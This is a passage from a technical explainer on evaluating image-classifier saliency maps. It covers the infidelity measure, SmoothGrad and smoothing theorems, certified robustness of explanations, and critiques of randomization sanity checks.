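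In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each attribution by whatever constant gave it the lowest infidelity. The gradient (3, 2) is twice (1.5, 1), so after this step both become (2, 4/3), and all three attributions tie at an infidelity of 4. Rescaling makes sense for pictures, since viewers see relative brightness and some methods produce scores in arbitrary units. But it removes the only difference between the two methods here, along with the penalty for scores that add up to the wrong total.

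### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Finding the best attribution for a given I is a least-squares problem. Write Δ for the actual drop f(x) − f(x − I), and IIᵀ for the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is IᵢIⱼ. Multiplying out the square gives

INFD(Φ) = ΦᵀE[IIᵀ]Φ − 2ΦᵀE[IΔ] + E[Δ²]

This is a quadratic function of the scores, and it is lowest where its derivative is zero:

E[IIᵀ]Φ* = E[IΔ], and so Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹E[IΔ]

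The same formula gives the coefficients of a linear regression without an intercept. Each perturbation is a data point, the entries of I are the explanatory variables, and the drop is the outcome. In the product example, the perturbations are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), and every drop is 6. After multiplying both sides by 3, the equations are

8Φ₁ + 6Φ₂ = 24
6Φ₁ + 18Φ₂ = 36

and their solution is (2, 4/3).

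Yeh and colleagues write the optimum in a form that connects it to older methods. Let G(I) be the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x. By completeness, the drop Δ equals I·G(I), so

Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹E[IIᵀG(I)]

The optimum is thus a matrix-weighted average of these line averages, one for each perturbation. The paper describes it as a combination of Integrated Gradients, which supplies the line averages, and SmoothGrad, which averages over altered images.

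The optimum does not have to satisfy completeness. In the product example, it credits each feature with 4, which adds up to 8, but the output is 6. Sarpong and Commey write that methods minimize infidelity if they satisfy completeness in expectation (on average over the perturbations), but this isn't true in general. Crediting each feature with 4.5 satisfies this condition because it predicts the average drop of 6 exactly, but its infidelity is 4.5, slightly worse than the optimum's 4.

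The formula also needs an invertible matrix, and for images the matrix often isn't invertible. The background of an MNIST digit is already black, so setting those pixels to black changes nothing, and the data cannot determine their scores. Yeh and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, using a pseudo-inverse, or solving directly for the contribution of each pixel. The matrix also has more than 22 billion entries for an image of 150,000 numbers, so for ImageNet they merged the pixels into two-by-two blocks. They estimated each optimum from 20,000 random perturbations, which takes far more computation than a gradient map.

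### Familiar methods as special cases

Several existing methods turn out to be optimal for particular perturbations.

To obtain the gradient, let the perturbation I lower one randomly chosen feature by a small amount ε. Each perturbation involves only one score, so every error is zero when Φᵢ = (f(x) − f(x with xᵢ lowered by ε))/ε. This ratio approaches the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ as ε shrinks.

For occlusion, let I set one feature xᵢ to zero. The errors are again zero when xᵢΦᵢ equals the resulting drop in output, which is the feature's occlusion score. In the product example, this gives the same Φ as the gradient because the output is linear in each feature separately. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6, but removing the feature lowers the output by 9, so the optimal Φ is 3.

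Fixing I at x − x₀ gives the completeness rule. Infidelity is then a single squared error, which is zero whenever the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x₀). This is a weak test. In the product example, the attributions (1.5, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 2) all pass, although the last two ignore one of the features.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which features could be added to the baseline. In the product example, whichever feature arrives second adds all 6 points, so each feature gets 3. Yeh and colleagues obtain Shapley values by removing random subsets, and they give a subset of s out of d features a probability proportional to

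(d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. Their proof relies on a theorem from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, which shows that a weighted linear regression can compute Shapley values.

The formula divides by zero when s = d, so it does not define an ordinary probability distribution. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that the infinite weight on the full set acts as a constraint that forces the scores to add up to the total change. The constraint is essential, as the product example shows. If removing both features is w times as likely as removing either one alone, the optimum credits each feature with

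6(1 + w)/(1 + 2w)

With w = 0, this is 6, the occlusion score. With w = 1, it is 4, the optimum in the table. As w grows without limit, the result approaches 3, the Shapley value. The three results differ only because the evaluator removes both features together more or less often.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extended this kind of unification to eight methods by treating each as a linear approximation of the model in some neighborhood of the image. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients fit this framework if the approximation has to match the model's gradients instead of its outputs. SmoothGrad is optimal when the neighborhood is made by adding Gaussian noise to the image, and Integrated Gradients is optimal when it is made by dimming the image by a random factor. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not fit the framework.

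They also prove that an attribution accurate in one neighborhood must be inaccurate in some other neighborhood, unless the model is as simple as the approximation. To show how this affects evaluation, they explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and other methods based on removal or rescaling did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

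### A low score under a poor choice of I

The noisy baseline shows that an attribution can be optimal without being very informative. Yeh and colleagues introduced it because a single fixed baseline ignores noise in the input or in the baseline. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the least-squares solution simplifies to

Φ* = ḡ + k(x − x₀)

where ḡ is the average gradient of the model at the noisy baselines and k is a single number that makes the scores add up approximately. In the product example ḡ is zero, and the optimum is (12, 18)/(13 + σ²). It gives x₂ a higher score than x₁, although the model responds more strongly to x₁ at this input, because the scores are simply proportional to the input (2, 3).

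With a black baseline, the map is therefore the average gradient around a black image plus a faint or bright copy of the input. The average gradient is the same for every image that gets the same label. Yeh and colleagues observed that these maps clearly show MNIST digits, as well as areas that would raise the score if brightened, such as the space above a 6. Those areas come from the average gradient. The digit comes from k(x − x₀) and would appear for almost any network, as it does when a method multiplies by the input. The formula assumes that the noise can take any value, so clipping pixels to their valid range would change the details.

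Researchers who report infidelity today use very different perturbations. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 to each image in its evaluation. In the product example, noise of that size gives the gradient an infidelity of about 0.0000002 and Integrated Gradients about 0.0013, because it tests how the model responds very close to the input. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) instead replaces square patches and rescales each map. It acknowledges that any distribution of perturbations biases the evaluation, and it interprets its scores only as faithfulness under its own protocol. Infidelity values from these two papers are not comparable. *Objective criteria for explanations of machine learning models* (2021), a later survey of the criteria that Yeh's group had proposed, accordingly refers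 to a class of infidelity measures.

### Caption or picture

Yeh and colleagues tested whether people learn more from maps with lower infidelity. They trained two networks on images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. In the first network's training data, the picture and the caption always agreed. In the second network's data, the picture came from the wrong class 60 percent of the time, so only the caption was reliable.

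Both networks were more than 95 percent accurate on their own test images, but they used different evidence. The network trained on matching pairs was right 90 percent of the time when given only the picture and half the time when given only the caption. The other network was right half the time with only the picture and 98 percent of the time with only the caption. These results established whether each network relied on the picture or the caption.

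Sixteen people each saw eight examples, one for every combination of the two networks and four types of map. Each example included the image, the prediction and the map, and participants had to say whether the network relied on the picture or the caption. The optimal map minimized infidelity for perturbations that removed either the left half or the right half of the image.

| | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated Gradients | Optimal |
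|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Correct answers | 47% | 50% | 53% | 88% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with how well people do. The evidence for a general trend is thin because each type of map received only 32 answers. The first three types had 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, so each differs from the next by a single answer, and all three scores are consistent with guessing. Only the optimal map, with 28 correct answers, clearly helped.

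But the optimal map had an advantage over the others because its perturbations were based on the caption's location. Its infidelity could be zero because the scores in each half only had to add up to the drop from removing that half. An evaluator could have given people the same information without a map by removing each half in turn and reporting the two drops. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a caption detector when the location varies, but someone who already suspects the caption can test it directly. Saliency maps are most valuable when nobody has guessed what the model relies on, and this experiment did not test that situation.

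The experiment followed the design of the earlier captioned-picture study with the 52 percent result. That study comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, a method for testing whether a network uses a concept that people can name. Participants in that study saw maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales. The original paper reports the 52 percent as a share of the judgments, though Yeh and colleagues describe it as a share of the participants in their later survey of concept explanations.

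The participants were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so a user comparing both maps could not have known which to believe.

People using conventional maps therefore performed close to chance in both studies, even though the images and ways of answering differed. The bird-and-frog study suggests that the readers were not the main problem, because the same 16 people usually answered correctly when a map showed the two sources of evidence separately. The gradient maps may still have described the network's local response accurately, but the participants had a different question to answer.

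### The optimal map after randomization

Yeh and colleagues also ran a randomization test on the map that is optimal for square patches. They randomized the weights in the final layer of a ResNet-50, made new maps, and calculated the average rank correlation between the old and new maps. A lower correlation means the maps changed more.

| Rank correlation | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Square-patch optimum |
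|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With signs | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Absolute values | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

When the signs are kept, all five methods pass. The square-patch optimum has an advantage only with absolute values, where its correlation is about half that of the others. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that an explanation with low infidelity is also faithful to the model.

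The result fits the hypothesis, but part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Yeh and colleagues used only global attributions for ImageNet photographs, so the gradient in this table is gradient times input. All four conventional maps therefore multiply by the image, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown to preserve the image's outline under random weights. The square-patch optimum estimates each pixel's contribution directly, without multiplying by brightness. In the examples from the randomized network, the gradient-based maps concentrated on bright objects, whereas the square-patch maps highlighted seemingly random ones. A plain gradient map would have been a useful control because it also avoids the multiplication.

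Sampling error may also lower the correlation. The optimum comes from a random sample of perturbations, so two maps of the same network would differ somewhat. Repeating the calculation with the same weights would show by how much. The test also randomized only one layer rather than the full cascade, so it cannot show whether the optimum depends on the features in the lower layers.

### Infidelity and the two objections

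Infidelity answers part of the complaint about unfair evaluation. It requires no marked regions, so it does not penalize a map for highlighting background that the network used. The evaluator also has to state which perturbations' effects the attribution should predict, which makes it harder to judge a map by a claim it was not meant to support. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness alone does not determine what an explanation claims or which comparisons test it, so evaluators must justify those choices from the setting. They prove that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from measures that remove or keep only the most important features.

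A known optimum also makes the scores easier to interpret. A map of zeros predicts no drop, so its infidelity is E[Δ²], which is 36 in the product example, where the best possible value is 4. On that range, the gradient's 12 and the 6 of Integrated Gradients are both respectable and differ only modestly. Raw infidelity is hard to compare across networks because it depends on the scale of the model's output, and dividing by the value for a map of zeros would remove that effect.

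Blacking out a square can still produce an out-of-distribution input, so an attribution that predicts the resulting drop in output may reflect the network's response to black squares. The evaluator can choose gentler perturbations, but then infidelity measures something else. A method that is optimal for the chosen perturbation I will also score best by construction, and whether comparisons between methods are fair when the evaluator chooses I is a separate dispute.

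Against the charge of unfaithfulness, infidelity provides a direct test of whether a map predicts the model's behavior. It also sets a limit on methods whose maps ignore the model. Suppose a method gives the same attribution Φ for a trained network f and a randomized network g, whose drops are Δ_f and Δ_g. Since (a − b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b²,

INFD_f(Φ) + INFD_g(Φ) ≥ ½E[(Δ_f − Δ_g)²]

If the two networks respond differently to the perturbations, an unchanged map must therefore have a high infidelity for at least one of them. For example, suppose randomization changes the network from 3x₁ + x₂ to −2x₁ + 5x₂, and the input is (1, 4). Removing one feature at a time gives drops of 3 and 4 before randomization and −2 and 20 afterwards. For any single attribution, the two infidelities add up to at least 70.25. This minimum is lower if the evaluator rescales the map separately for each network.

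Infidelity can also detect a map that passes the randomization tests without explaining anything. For example, noise seeded with the network's weights passes those tests but does not predict how hiding part of the image changes the network's output.

However, a method with a better infidelity score can still fail a randomization test. In the ImageNet experiments by Yeh and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation had lower infidelity than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although its maps barely depend on the layers that decide the class. A map that outlines the main object can predict fairly well which patches will lower the score, even if it doesn't reflect how the network tells classes apart. To detect this failure, the evaluator would have to choose f as the difference between two class scores, so that the map has to predict what favors one class over the other.

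## Averaging maps over nearby inputs

Infidelity is measured on one image at a time, so a method can score well on two nearly identical images and still produce very different maps for them. Smoothing addresses this instability by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of an image.

### The SmoothGrad procedure

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced smoothing because gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. They suspected that the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the input. They followed the derivatives for one pixel along a short line from a photograph to an altered copy that looked identical. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed significantly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They argued that an average of the gradient over nearby inputs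 would be more meaningful than the gradient at any single point.

SmoothGrad has five steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make a noisy copy of the image by adding a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Calculate the gradient map of the class score for that copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n maps.
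5. Average the n maps, entry by entry.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level and the number of copies by eye. On Inception v3, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values gave the best balance between a clean map and a recognizable object, though the ideal level varied between images. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so with 50 copies it is about a seventh of the spread among the individual maps, and halving it takes 200 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) still used 10 percent noise and 50 copies to map which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction.

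In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than gradient or Integrated Gradients maps, especially when the object had a plain background. This is evidence that SmoothGrad maps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. The researchers acknowledged that the scattered pixels in gradient maps might accurately show what the network uses.

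SmoothGrad averages derivatives with their signs, so a derivative that is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half averages to zero. A common variant averages the squares instead and gives that pixel a score of 1. The added noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and puts their share as high as 12.6 percent in one experiment. Any noise level can push a black pixel out of range, because half of the random numbers make it darker than black.

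Smoothing also works with other attribution methods and other kinds of noise. Yeh and colleagues write the general form as

Φₖ(x) = ∫ Φ(z) k(x, z) dz

The averaged map for an image x is a weighted average of the maps for nearby images z. The kernel k(x, z) is the weight of each map, and the weights add up to 1. SmoothGrad uses a Gaussian kernel and gradient maps. The averaged map has the same weaknesses as the underlying method, such as Guided Backpropagation's insensitivity to the class.

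Averaging the derivatives of a function gives the same result as averaging the function and then taking the derivative. A SmoothGrad map that averages gradients over enough noisy copies of an image is therefore the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier. The blurred classifier's score for an image is the average of the original classifier's scores for its noisy copies.

### A gradient that keeps flipping

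Yeh and colleagues use a function of two inputs to show how smoothing could make a map both steadier and more faithful. Let m be the distance |a − b| rounded down to a whole number. Then

f(a, b) = max(a, b) − m/2 if m is even
f(a, b) = min(a, b) + (m + 1)/2 if m is odd

(The paper prints the distance itself where this version has m, but its reported values match the rounded version.)

| Input (a, b) | Distance | m | Output | Gradient |
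|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 11.9) | 8.1 | 8 | 16 | (1, 0) |
| (20, 12.1) | 7.9 | 7 | 16.1 | (0, 1) |
| (20, 15.9) | 4.1 | 4 | 18 | (1, 0) |

Raising b from 11.9 to 12.1 barely changes the output but flips the gradient. At (20, 11.9), the gradient gives b no importance, although raising b by 4 would raise the output by 2.

With a held at 20, as b rises toward 20, the output alternately stays flat for one unit of b and climbs for the next. Over longer distances, it rises by an average of half a unit for every unit of b. The next table shows the average gradient when b varies evenly around its starting value.

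| Variation in b | Map at (20, 11.9) | Map at (20, 12.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Up to 0.05 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Up to 0.2 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Up to 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Smoothing has no effect here until its range reaches the nearest flip. It removes the difference completely once its range covers a full cycle of one flat stretch and one climb. Yeh and colleagues average over a very large region and get a map close to (0.5, 0.5) everywhere.

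The smoothed map also predicts large changes better. Raising b by 4 from either (20, 11.9) or (20, 12.1) raises the output by 2. The gradient predicts a rise of 0 from the first point and 4 from the second, while the smoothed map, (0.5, 0.5), predicts 2 from both. The gradient is better for tiny changes. Raising b from 11.9 to 11.95 leaves the output at 16, as the gradient predicts, but the smoothed map predicts a rise of 0.025.

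The example also shows why an oversensitive map must be wrong somewhere. If the true change is the same at two neighboring points but the predictions differ by 4, at least one prediction is off by 2 or more. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that when a map is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be high at some nearby input.

### Why averaging limits sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing cannot raise max-sensitivity above its local average:

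SENS(Φₖ, x) ≤ ∫ SENS(Φ, z) k(x, z) dz

Suppose the image moves by u. If the noise has the same distribution around every image, each noisy copy z also moves by u, so the smoothed map changes by the average of Φ(z + u) − Φ(z). The length of this average is at most the average length of the individual changes, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Each individual change is no larger than the largest change possible at its z, so the smoothed map changes by at most the average of these largest changes.

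The theorem does not guarantee that smoothing helps at every image. At (20, 11.5), the toy function's gradient stays at (1, 0) if b moves by up to 0.1, so its sensitivity to b is zero. If the map is smoothed over values of b from 11 to 12, raising b by 0.1 changes it from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), a change of length 0.14. Smoothing makes the map less stable at this point because it brings in the flips at the edges of the range. The theorem still holds because the local average is 0.28, which is larger than 0.14. A fifth of the points in the range are within 0.1 of a flip, and each flip has length 1.41.

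The published scores also depart from the theorem's assumptions in two ways. The theorem assumes an exact average, but in practice the average is estimated using random noise, so two runs give slightly different maps for the same image. Yeh and colleagues also rescaled every map to length 1 before measuring its sensitivity. If averaging shrinks a map to a tenth of its length, rescaling magnifies the remaining changes tenfold. Smoothing could therefore leave a published score unchanged or make it worse without contradicting the theorem.

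### When averaging lowers infidelity

The other theorem gives conditions under which smoothing lowers infidelity. Write Δ(z) for f(z) − f(z − I), the actual drop when perturbation I alters image z. Three quantities matter, each averaged over the perturbations and the nearby images z:

- A is the average of (I·Φ(z) − Δ(x))², the squared error when the neighbors' maps predict the drops at x.
- B is the average of (I·Φ(z) − Δ(z))², the squared error when they predict the drops at their own images. This is the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps.
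- D is the average of (Δ(z) − Δ(x))², which measures how much the actual drops vary between neighbors.

The constant C₁ is the largest value of D/A over all images. It is small when the model's drops vary little compared with the errors in the maps. C₂ is the largest value of INFD(Φₖ)/A. It cannot exceed 1, and it is small when the neighbors' errors have opposite signs and cancel. For example, errors of 3 and −1 have an average of 1 and an average square of 5, so the ratio is 1²/5 = 0.2.

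The paper states that if C₁ ≤ 1/√2, then

INFD(Φₖ, x) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × B

The condition is too loose. At C₁ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, the denominator is −0.68, which would make the upper bound negative. Infidelity is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. The denominator is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4.

A short derivation gives a better bound. The error I·Φ(z) − Δ(x) is the sum of I·Φ(z) − Δ(z) and Δ(z) − Δ(x). By the triangle inequality for root-mean-square values,

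√A ≤ √B + √D

Since D ≤ C₁A, this becomes

(1 − √C₁)√A ≤ √B

If C₁ is below 1, both sides can be squared to give A ≤ B/(1 − √C₁)². The definition of C₂ then gives

INFD(Φₖ, x) ≤ C₂A ≤ C₂/(1 − √C₁)² × B

The new denominator equals 1 − 2√C₁ + C₁, so it is never smaller than the printed one. With C₁ = 0.16, the printed bound is 5C₂B and the new one is about 2.8C₂B. The smoothed map's infidelity is then certain to be lower than the neighbors' average if C₂ is below 0.36.

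The toy function is an ideal case. If the perturbation raises b by 4, the output rises by 2 everywhere, so D and C₁ are zero. When the smoothing covers a full cycle, half of the neighbors' gradients predict a rise that is 2 too low and half predict one that is 2 too high. These errors cancel, so C₂ is also zero. The unsmoothed maps have an infidelity of 4, and the smoothed map has an infidelity of 0.

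For a real network, we can use the theorem to explain how smoothing can help, but not to predict whether it will. Calculating C₂ requires already knowing the infidelity of the smoothed map, because that is its numerator. Yeh and colleagues rely on experiments to show that smoothing helps in practice.

### Results on three datasets

Yeh and colleagues averaged their scores over 50 images. They made each smoothed map from 200 copies of the image, changing each pixel value by up to 0.2. They used a flat kernel, which weights all such copies equally, instead of a Gaussian one. To measure max-sensitivity, they changed pixel values by up to 0.1. The tables show scores before and after smoothing, and lower scores are better. In the bottom row, the first column uses the optimal map for noisy baselines, and the other columns use the optimal map for square patches.

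| Max-sensitivity | MNIST, local | MNIST, global | CIFAR-10, global | ImageNet, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 0.56 → 0.28 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.16 → 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.58 → 0.29 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 1.09 → 0.41 |
| Optimal map | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

| Infidelity | MNIST, local | MNIST, global | CIFAR-10, global | ImageNet, global |
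|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 → 1.84 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.75 → 1.52 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4.13 → 1.84 | 2.38 → 1.88 | 15.99 → 13.93 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Optimal map | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Smoothing improved 22 of the 24 scores and left two unchanged. It roughly halved sensitivity on ImageNet and reduced it even more for local attributions on MNIST. The improvement in infidelity varied more. The gradient's infidelity fell by 55 percent for local attributions on MNIST, 13 percent on CIFAR-10 and only 4 percent on ImageNet. With 50 images and no error bars, the ImageNet fall from 0.25 to 0.24 could easily be chance.

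The evidence may also be less varied than it looks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation have almost identical scores, although the two methods usually produce very different maps. Perhaps Guided Backpropagation's altered ReLU rule did not take effect in those networks, in which case the two rows come from nearly the same experiment.

The ImageNet column shows that fixing unfaithfulness does not necessarily fix fragility. The optimal map for square patches has by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33. Two unrelated maps of length 1 would be about 1.41 apart, so a slight change to the image produced an almost unrelated map. Both maps could still predict the effect of hiding a patch. The patches were at least 10 pixels wide, so raising one pixel's score and lowering its neighbor's by the same amount would leave most predictions unchanged.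 Sampling error may add to the instability, since Yeh and colleagues estimated the 12,544 scores in each map from only 20,000 perturbations.

Too much smoothing can make a saliency map less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* runs a larger check on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's average max-sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.64 and its infidelity from 83.3 to 66.9. The infidelity values are on a different scale from those of Yeh and colleagues, but the 20 percent reduction is much larger than their 4 percent.

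The same paper proposes a way to approximate a local average without making noisy copies. On the backward pass, it replaces the on-off gate of each ReLU with a graded one, which lets part of the signal through when the unit is close to switching. This gave a max-sensitivity of 0.12 and an infidelity of 6.0. Adding SmoothGrad worsened both scores, to 0.22 and 8.1, so a map that is already smooth may not benefit from further averaging.

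### Random noise and deliberate attacks

The max-sensitivity scores come from 50 random points per image, so they are only weak evidence that smoothing protects maps against deliberate attacks. If one in a million of the allowed changes would seriously disturb a map, 50 random points have a 0.005 percent chance of including such a change.

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked saliency maps by searching for changes to an image that would push the highest-ranked pixels out of the top quarter of the map without changing the label. In an ordinary MNIST network, 57.3 percent of the top-quarter pixels stayed there, and hardly more, 58.5 percent, did so in a network trained to resist attacks on its labels. Yeh and colleagues had found a large drop in max-sensitivity after similar training, but they measured it with random points rather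 than an attack. The two studies also used different networks and training procedures, and the attack by Levine and colleagues was fairly strong, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Training against attacks on the map itself worked better. Levine and colleagues penalized the network whenever an attack changed its gradient map. More than 80 percent of the map's top quarter then survived attack, with only a slight loss of accuracy, though a more effective attack may still exist.

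### Guarantees from smoothing

A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proven limit on what any attack can do. Levine and colleagues obtained one from the noise that SmoothGrad already uses. Let h(x) be a pixel's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let h̄(x) be its average under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the image by a distance ρ then changes F⁻¹(h̄) by at most ρ/σ for any network.

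For example, suppose one pixel has an average score of 0.9 and another has 0.6, with σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05. Then ρ/σ is 0.25. The higher score can fall no lower than 0.85 and the lower one can rise no higher than 0.69, so no attack of size ρ can reverse their order.

This leads to a guarantee for the K highest-ranked pixels. If the pixel ranked i is certain to stay above the one ranked 2K − i, at least i of the top K must remain there. With K = 100, at least 80 pixels remain if the 80th is certain to stay above the 120th. To leave fewer than 80, an attack would have to bring at least 21 new pixels into the top 100. At least one of them would have started below rank 120 and would have to overtake one of the original top 80.

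Ordinary SmoothGrad gets no useful guarantee this way. With 50 copies of an ImageNet photograph, the allowance for sampling error is 0.395 per score, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues cut the allowance to 0.031 by using 8,192 copies, but the guarantees were still poor. This is probably because a few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, so scaling the largest to 1 leaves most of the other scores close together near zero.

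Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, assigns 1 to the highest-ranked pixels in each noisy copy (the top 10 percent, for example) and 0 to the rest. The average is the fraction of copies in which each pixel reached the top group. This gave useful guarantees on ImageNet. In attacks on CIFAR-10 images, a slightly relaxed version was significantly more robust than SmoothGrad, but no more robust than the variant that averages squares.

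The guarantees cover only very small changes. In their ImageNet experiments, Levine and colleagues set the limit ρ to 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and distance measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Changing a single color value by 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 exceeds that limit. The strongest alterations by Ghorbani and colleagues could change every color value by that much, for a distance of about 12, or about 400 times the limit.

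Later work tightened and extended the guarantees. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted a technique for protecting private data and extended the guarantees to other measures of the distance between inputs, including the largest change to any one pixel. In experiments, its maps were about 10 percent more robust than those of Sparsified SmoothGrad. A certificate can understate a map's real stability. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) certified saliency maps for images of traffic signs, and the best attacks needed changes four to five times as large as the certified limit.

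### Certifying individual pixels

A guarantee that 80 of the top 100 pixels will survive does not identify them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They make 100 noisy copies of an image and check whether each pixel falls in the top K percent of each copy's map. A statistical test then labels the pixel "important" if it would be in that group more than 75 percent of the time, "unimportant" if it would be outside it more than 75 percent of the time, and uncertain otherwise. The first two labels cannot change while the image moves by less than

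R = σF⁻¹(0.75)

With σ = 0.15, R is about 0.10. The procedure works with any attribution method, since it needs only the finished maps.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. They could certify almost no pixels for the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients when the maps scored the input pixels. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. The poor result for gradients is consistent with the guarantees for Sparsified SmoothGrad, which only compare pixels with each other. A pixel that reaches the top group in 40 percent of copies can be guaranteed to stay above one that reaches it in 5 percent, even though the first is too inconsistent to be labeled important.

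Anani and colleagues tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place by joining four photographs of different classes into a grid and making a map for one class. They measured the share of pixels certified as important that fell inside the photograph of that class. RISE and LRP combined stability with good localization. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps became highly stable when computed at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged, but their certified pixels fell inside the right photograph no more often than chance would predict. On a ResNet-18, these maps were nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. Deleting their certified pixels still made the network's confidence fall steeply, probably because the pattern of holes disrupted the image.

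## Do the randomization tests show that a map is unfaithful?

A method that fails a randomization test is a poor tool for debugging, but the failure doesn't prove that its map of the trained network is wrong. Passing proves even less, because random noise also passes. Critics have objected to how experimenters compared the maps, which tasks they trained the networks on, and how much of a network survives randomization. The tests also conflict with the infidelity measure. On photographs, Guided Backpropagation fails the tests but predicts the effect of hiding part of the image more accurately than some methods that pass.

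### When an unchanged map is a fault

Suppose a hospital finds that its skin-cancer classifier relies on the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. It retrains the classifier on images without rulers and makes new maps to see whether this worked. A method that gives the same map for both networks can't show whether the retraining worked, even if the map was accurate for one of them. Critics of the randomization tests agree that a map should depend on the model it explains (Yona and Greenfeld, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*; Binder, Weber and colleagues, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022).

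However, an unchanged map is a fault only if the original and randomized networks respond differently to changes in the image, since networks that respond in the same way should have the same map. Lin and colleagues make this precise for methods that remove features. If two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε, with or without features hidden, their occlusion scores differ by at most 2ε. An occlusion map can therefore stay the same after randomization only if the drops in output it measures stay the same, a guarantee that Guided Backpropagation lacks.

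### Lost signs and black pixels

The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits hardly changed as the network became random. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, blamed this result on two choices in the analysis.

One was ignoring the signs of the scores. The other was including the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical digit. With a black baseline, these pixels always score zero, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. In a simulation with random positive scores, two maps that shared zeros in half their positions had a correlation above 0.8. With zeros in 80 percent of positions, the expected correlation is about 0.98, even though the other scores are unrelated.

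Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the cascade on 50 digits. The correlation between signed attributions fell to zero. When they used absolute values and counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was random and leveled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by pairs of random vectors gave almost the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image, not the trained weights.

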